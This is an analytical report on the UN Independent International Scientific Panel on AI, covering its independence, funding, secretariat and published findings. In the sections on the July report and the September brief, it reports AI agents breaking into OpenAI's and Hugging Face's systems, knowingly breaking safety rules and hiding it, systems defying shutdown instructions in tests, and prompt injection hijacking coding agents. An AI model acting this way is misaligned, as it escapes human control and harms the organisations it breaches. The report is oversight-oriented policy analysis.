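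Two older bodies took the opposite approach. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, each have a plenary of member states. Oweke's comparison comes down to four differences:

| | IPCC | IPBES | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rules of procedure | Governments | Governments | The members |
| Influences the choice of questions | Governments | Governments | The members, within the resolution |
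| Approves the summary | Governments | Governments | The members |
| Time per assessment | 6 to 7 years | 3 years | 1 year |

In both older bodies, experts still assess the evidence and draft the reports. Governments have the most influence at the end, when their delegates go through the climate panel's summary line by line.

The Panel works much faster without government approval. Its members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said at the launch that they wrote it in about a month and a half, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. A process like the climate panel's would be too slow for a technology that changes this fast. The United Nations University (2025) had argued before the Panel started work that AI needs faster reporting than traditional scientific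 panels have developed. Leaving governments out also means that none of them can veto the text. The climate panel approves its summaries by consensus, so under its rules the United States could have held up any sentence about an American company.

Shorter cycles mean weaker review and less commitment from governments. Long cycles give outside experts time to find mistakes in several drafts. The Panel described its July report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most of this consultation is still to come. Oweke adds that thematic briefs get less scrutiny than annual reports. A government that has approved a climate summary line by line can't easily dismiss it a month later, but no government has endorsed anything the Panel has written.

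On balance, trading review for speed seems right for AI, because a thoroughly reviewed report on the models of 2020 would be of little use in 2026. But the Panel could restore some review without giving governments a veto, for example by publishing drafts for comment and responding to the comments.

### Members from technology companies

Governments agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. Even so, Oweke counts four members with primary positions at such firms in the United States, and notes that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The biographies point to these four:

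- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya
- Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind and works in Paris
- Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta
- Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford

By a broader count, at least eight members currently hold posts at companies, including the Russian bank Sberbank and three smaller firms that members founded or run.

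Including such people is useful because they know how companies train and test their models, much of which outsiders never see. Four members out of 40 can't dictate a text, but they could soften one if the Panel works by consensus and a few objections are enough to remove a sentence.

The Panel's first thematic brief is some evidence that the AI industry doesn't control it. The brief covers an incident in summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), criticises lapses in basic cybersecurity and finds that safeguards aren't keeping pace with what AI can do. A panel controlled by the industry would be unlikely to choose that subject. However, no member's biography mentions a job at OpenAI, although Tadesse works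 for Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder. A similar brief about Google or Meta would be a harder test, because each of these OpenAI competitors employs a member of the Panel.

Companies can also influence the Panel through the evidence it uses. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the July report warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on results from developers, or groups close to them, for its claims about AI capabilities. The criticism has merit, but the Panel can't entirely avoid this reliance, because the resolution restricts it to existing research and the developer's own tests are often the only ones available for the newest models. The Panel can still mark which findings depend on a company's own claims.

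### Ukraine's objection to the Russian expert

Ukraine abstained in February because it had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The only Russian on the Panel is Andrei Neznamov, who is managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank but does not run the bank. He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, so Ukraine was right about the close links.

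To keep members independent, the UN has them serve in a personal capacity. They have the formal UN status of "experts on mission". Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, and UN regulations on conduct apply to them. Links to governments are common on the Panel. For example, Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A rule against such links would exclude many people who know how governments use AI.

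A promise is hard to verify, however, and a member who contradicts their government can face serious consequences at home. Neznamov seems to face more of this risk than Matsuo or Lu. The main protection against government influence is that he is one of 40 members and, as far as outsiders can tell, can't block publication on his own. Nobody has pointed to a passage in the Panel's work that reflects Russian influence.

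Tucker and colleagues raise a more general concern that governments might filter the reports before publication. The available evidence is against this. The FAQ rules out UN review or approval of the findings, and the July report says the Panel had "full discretion" over its content. Governments have more influence over the Panel's future, through the high-level review and the next round of appointments.

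### Who pays

Resolution 79/325 gave the Panel no budget of its own. When a journalist asked Guterres in February how a UN that was running out of money would support it, he said there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

The Panel's money and other help came from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation with roots in technology wealth. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks these four donors and says the Panel couldn't have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues object that the report gives no amounts, no conditions and no split between money and help in kind. The resolution calls for voluntary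 contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". Naming the donors meets that only in part, because readers can't tell whether a donor paid for a few flights or for most of the operation.

All three donor governments have nationals on the Panel, four in total, and Spain also co-led the negotiations and hosted the Madrid meeting. The Assembly had appointed the members before the July report named any donors, and none of the three governments has AI companies on the scale of those in the United States or China, so the overlap is less concerning than it may look. The Omidyar money is harder to judge without knowing its size. It is also difficult to find critics of AI governance who have no connection to the same few funders. Tech Policy Press published Tucker and colleagues' critique with a note disclosing that the outlet has also received Omidyar grants.

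A sharper accusation came on 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported for the British outlet Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That doesn't amount to admitting that a donor changed a finding, because a conflict of interest is a situation that could bias someone's judgement. The brief's criticism of OpenAI also counts against the idea that money simply bought leniency.

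Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the Panel's donor list, but the list covers only contributions to the Panel itself, not funding for members' own organisations. The Panel hasn't published any individual declarations of interests, which readers would need to find out who funds LawZero, Rappler or a member's university laboratory.

### Who runs the secretariat

The UN is also a source of pressure. Its agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, as Oweke points out, so they have reason to want control of a panel on AI. He writes that member states therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They also preferred to draw the secretariat from a working group of many agencies rather than give it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

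That office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat anyway, and his staff handle fundraising, logistics and communications. ITU and UNESCO also provide people, so the three bodies that reviewed the candidates now support those selected. Nine "rapporteurs" from five parts of the UN helped with the July report, including officials from its human rights office and peacekeeping department.

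According to the FAQ, the secretariat plays an "enabling" role and does not direct the scientific work. The one concrete safeguard is that the three people from the United Nations University who help with drafting and editing answer to the Panel on substance and to the university only on administrative matters. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the whole secretariat and the scientific work, arguing that the digital office has its own policy agenda.

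In February, Guterres said he hoped the Panel would help clarify how armed forces use AI, which the resolution puts outside its remit. At the July launch, he drew his own lesson from the report and told governments "do not wait", then left the room before the Co-Chairs spoke, out of respect for their independence. Bengio then explained that the Panel makes no recommendations because these would politicise its work. Journalists heard both messages within minutes, and a government that dislikes Guterres's message could easily blame the Panel for it.

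### Rules the Panel has not published

As of early December 2026, the Panel doesn't appear to have published the operating procedures that the UK asked for in February or a conflict-of-interest policy of its own. Members are subject to the general UN regulations for experts on mission and must disclose their interests. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it doesn't specify who checks them or when a member must step aside.

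Other scientific bodies do more, though not all of them publish everything:

| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search them in a public database |
| World Health Organization | Disclosed ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Each expert makes a public declaration |

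The first three rows come from Tucker and colleagues. The fourth is from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, which describes a group of 60 experts who advise on the EU's AI Act. The IPCC's example shows that there are respectable alternatives to publishing members' declarations. If members have good reasons for privacy, an independent committee could read their declarations and decide which reports each member should stay out of. Tucker and colleagues argue for both publication and a committee, since publishing declarations changes little if nobody can act on them.

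Without a published decision rule, the reports are also harder to interpret. Ressa told journalists that the July report was "the minimum we all agree on", but according to its disclaimer, no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa's description implies that any member could strike out a finding, so whatever remains has unanimous support. Under the disclaimer, a majority could keep a finding over serious objections, and readers wouldn't know which findings those were. Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the choice of subjects. They think the emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. They don't doubt anyone's integrity, but they see no published method that would show the subjects were chosen for other reasons.

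In the Panel's defence, its 40 members had other jobs and four months to organise themselves and write a report, without the instructions that governments gave the climate and biodiversity panels, though this excuse gets weaker with time. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment that the UK commissioned. The UK government has published the principles and procedures for that report's advisory panel, which he could use as a model. Oweke expects the choices made before the first full annual report to determine whether the Panel can command authority, so the members have until about May 2027 to settle and publish their rules.

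## What the Panel has published, and how useful it is

So far the Panel has published two documents, a general report in July 2026 and a brief on a single incident in September. It finished the first, its *Preliminary Report*, about four months after the members first met on 3 March. The report draws on existing research, as the resolution requires, and lists 386 references. It represents a "broad consensus" among the members, not agreement on every point.

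The members treat the preliminary report as a starting point. In a press release on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The evidence was also becoming dated when the preliminary report came out. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Ressa told journalists that the numbers run through May, which "already feels like a while ago".

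### Main findings of the July report

The Panel mainly warns that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to test or control them. Its evidence on capabilities comes partly from benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel cautions that a model may have memorised published answers, and that once several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is better.

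A second measure avoids the ceiling. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a range of software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI agent fails about half the time. The Panel says this length has been doubling every four to seven months, which means it grows between a little more than threefold and eightfold a year. The Panel's chart shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. The measure covers only certain software tasks, so it is weak evidence of how well an agent would run a clinic or negotiate a contract.

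On safeguards, the Panel reports that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that some models can recognise when they are being tested. In the worst case it cites, instructions hidden in documents led coding agents to run an attacker's commands 84% of the time. The Panel also found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Agents could still obey nearly all the time without such a guarantee, but nobody has a reliable way to predict when they won't. Unlike the drug and aircraft industries, the AI industry has no standard system of independent testing.

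The figures on computing power, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, come from a count of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers. The count omits clusters that governments or companies keep secret, so the real shares may differ somewhat. The US lead is smaller in notable AI models than in computing power. By the Panel's figures, US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 (about a third of the total) and the rest of the world 13. Companies developed 91% of notable models, so they made most of the decisions about safeguards and release.

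For a government without an AI industry, the findings on everyday uses may matter more. AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening prevented harm because an existing care network treated the people it identified. In a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in maths practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave guided hints improved it by 127%. But the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test, which suggests they had learned less than their practice scores indicated.

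Language is a more basic obstacle. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry can act on a finding like that by testing a tool in local languages before buying it, and it doesn't need a view on the future of advanced AI to do so.

### The evidence dilemma

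The Panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which they can either act early with little evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late to be useful. At the July launch, Bengio used research on jobs to explain how this happens.

A labour minister who wants to know whether young people are losing jobs to AI will find that the Panel cites two studies with different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found effects near zero on employment, hours and wages in Denmark.

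If the minister waits for more studies, Bengio said each takes a year or two, and by then it describes the effects of older AI systems. If the Panel's doubling times hold, the software tasks that agents can finish will be at least six times longer in 18 months. But if the Danish result is the better guide, a large retraining programme now would waste money that the country needs elsewhere. Long-range forecasts vary too widely to settle the matter, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

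Bengio answered that governments should prepare for several plausible futures. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and people can invoke the dilemma to support early action against almost any feared harm. The report also makes a more practical suggestion, which is to shorten the wait for evidence. National statistical offices could measure effects on jobs sooner if AI developers gave them access to usage data in a form that protects privacy.

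### Gaps and limits

At the end of the report, the Panel lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks add up to gains for a whole economy
- what AI will do to the number and quality of jobs
- how far AI helps non-state groups misuse chemical and biological technology
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals, for which there is no standard reporting
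- the full effects of the global supply chain, from mining to disposal
- whether existing tools for governing AI work in practice
- the cumulative effects on individuals and societies

The sixth gap is the most awkward for a body meant to inform policy, because the Panel can't tell governments which governance instruments work. It counted over 40 types, from laws to voluntary company commitments.

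Because of the military exclusion, the Panel leaves out autonomous weapons and the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. It has otherwise read the exclusion fairly narrowly, since it discusses at length how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws, a skill with obvious military uses.

The Panel planned further briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and governance instruments. It also offered to take on tasks from member states, though the resolution doesn't require it to.

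### The brief on OpenAI's agents

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), the Panel's first brief, deals with events between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. The Panel published it on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", which it can still revise.

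The Panel considers the way companies now train agents a more serious problem than the lapses in basic cybersecurity. It concluded that this training can give agents goals nobody intended, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. In the Panel's press release, Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident. People stopped the agents this time, but the Panel thinks this does not guarantee that they could stop more capable ones.

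The Panel also concluded that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports across borders. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems, but presented these methods as options without recommending any.

The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. By "loss of control" it means that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It also refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. This seems right, because one incident can show that something is possible but not how often it will happen. Still, a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on prevention needs at least a rough idea of the size of the risk, and the Panel could have reported the range of expert estimates and explained how little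 they agree.

#### Misalignment or misconduct

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel misread the incident. They say that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules will take harmful shortcuts. They would treat the breach as corporate misconduct and rely on liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Governments could then act without taking a position on catastrophic risks that scientists dispute.

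The two diagnoses are compatible. A company can be at fault because it trained agents that pursue goals nobody wanted and then failed to contain them, and the Panel traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". The disagreement is about the remedy. The Panel discusses liability, but says it is hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. Those problems look manageable for a breach like this one, where everyone knows which company ran the agents. They would be much harder to solve after a disaster that no company could pay for, so governments would need rules for such cases that apply before the harm occurs.

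Tucker and colleagues have a stronger point about the brief's language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply humanlike minds. Yet it writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. This wording attributes a motive to the agents, whose written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what caused their behaviour.

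Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made a related complaint about the July report, though he thought one line sensible, in which the Panel identified design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

### What governments gain from it

The Panel is most clearly useful to countries that can't assess AI models themselves. By the Panel's account, that is most countries, including many rich ones. Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, said the report gives decision makers a shared scientific language, as UN News reported in *‘The science is here’* (2026). Ressa said the report's lack of policy advice makes it usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila". Both have an interest in praising the report, but their argument is sound, because a small country's delegate can quote the Panel in a negotiation without having to trust an American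 company or the Chinese government.

The baseline offers less evidence where countries need it most. The Panel admits that economic research on AI concentrates on advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and that policy built on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. When an Indian journalist asked how her country was doing, Bengio answered that the report doesn't examine particular countries. Language also limits who can read the full report, which the UN's page offers only in English and French, although the executive summary is available in all six official UN languages.

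#### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Five months before the Panel's report, Bengio's other group published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The two projects compare as follows:

| | The Panel | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UN General Assembly resolution | UK initiative that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park |
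| Leadership | Bengio and Ressa | Bengio |
| Authors | 40 members whom the Assembly appointed | A writing team and outside contributors, with an expert advisory panel |
| Secretariat | UN staff | UK AI Security Institute |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |

The two reports overlap. Bernhard Schölkopf, a German member of the Panel, also contributed to the other report. The Panel cites that report in at least seven places, including for the evidence dilemma. A ministry that had already read it would probably learn little from the Panel about the risks of the most advanced models. The Panel adds more on health, farming, schools, languages and jobs. It also has a mandate from a body in which every country has a vote.

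The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that no single assessment could be fast, rigorous and inclusive, so several should complement each other. It suggested that the UN focus on political legitimacy, through periodic reports with deep involvement from member states. The Assembly instead left the writing to experts, which made the Panel's work more like the existing report.

#### Signs of light review

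The executive summary has errors that another round of outside review might have caught. It says that automated chemistry laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery tenfold, but the body of the report gives a tenfold increase in data throughput. A laboratory can collect far more data without finding useful materials any faster. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the body gives roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for the United States. Neither error changes a main conclusion, but both are in the part that most ministers will read.

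A more serious charge is that the Panel may have missed relevant evidence. According to *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal security blog flyingpenguin, the Panel's discussion of Mythos relies on the developer's own account and ignores work that the firm AISLE published in April. AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings with eight openly released models. The post's description of the Panel's main example as "disproven" goes too far, because finding a flaw again after someone has described it is easier than discovering it. But if AISLE's results hold up, the Panel should have mentioned them, since they bear on whether only a few companies have this capability.

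#### A yearly report in a fast field

One figure Ressa chose for the launch shows how quickly a yearly report can go out of date. The Panel reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. At that pace, more than two percentage points a month, the top score would rise about another 28 points in the year before the next report.

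The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have had working groups report every six months and publish preliminary drafts first. The thematic briefs could serve much the same purpose. The September brief came out about two months after the events it covers, which is quick for a group of 40 unpaid experts, but it is the only one so far. The findings about slower-changing issues also stay useful for longer than the benchmark scores. For example, testing a medical tool in Tigrinya is no less important now than it was in July.

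#### Evidence without advice

The Panel can't make recommendations, so it's also uncertain whether its work will change anything. An AFP reporter reminded the Co-Chairs that climate scientists had spent decades describing climate change while governments did too little about it. Bengio replied that finding agreement on policy is the Dialogue's job.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the Panel with confronting the concentration of AI more directly than earlier UN documents did, but faults it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. That is mostly a complaint about the Panel's mandate, but the Panel comes closer to giving advice than its Co-Chairs suggest. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular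 talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. It is odd for a UN body that disclaims policy advice to say this about the UN, and a government hostile to the UN's role could use the remark to question the rest of what the Panel writes.

Governments show signs of paying attention. Bengio said that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the concentration of power and their own dependence on foreign AI. He also attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the September brief came out. No government has prominently changed a law, a budget or a purchasing rule because of the Panel's findings, but five months is a short time for that, and officials who use a report often don't name it. A better early test would be whether delegates in New York cite the Panel's evidence when they disagree with each other.
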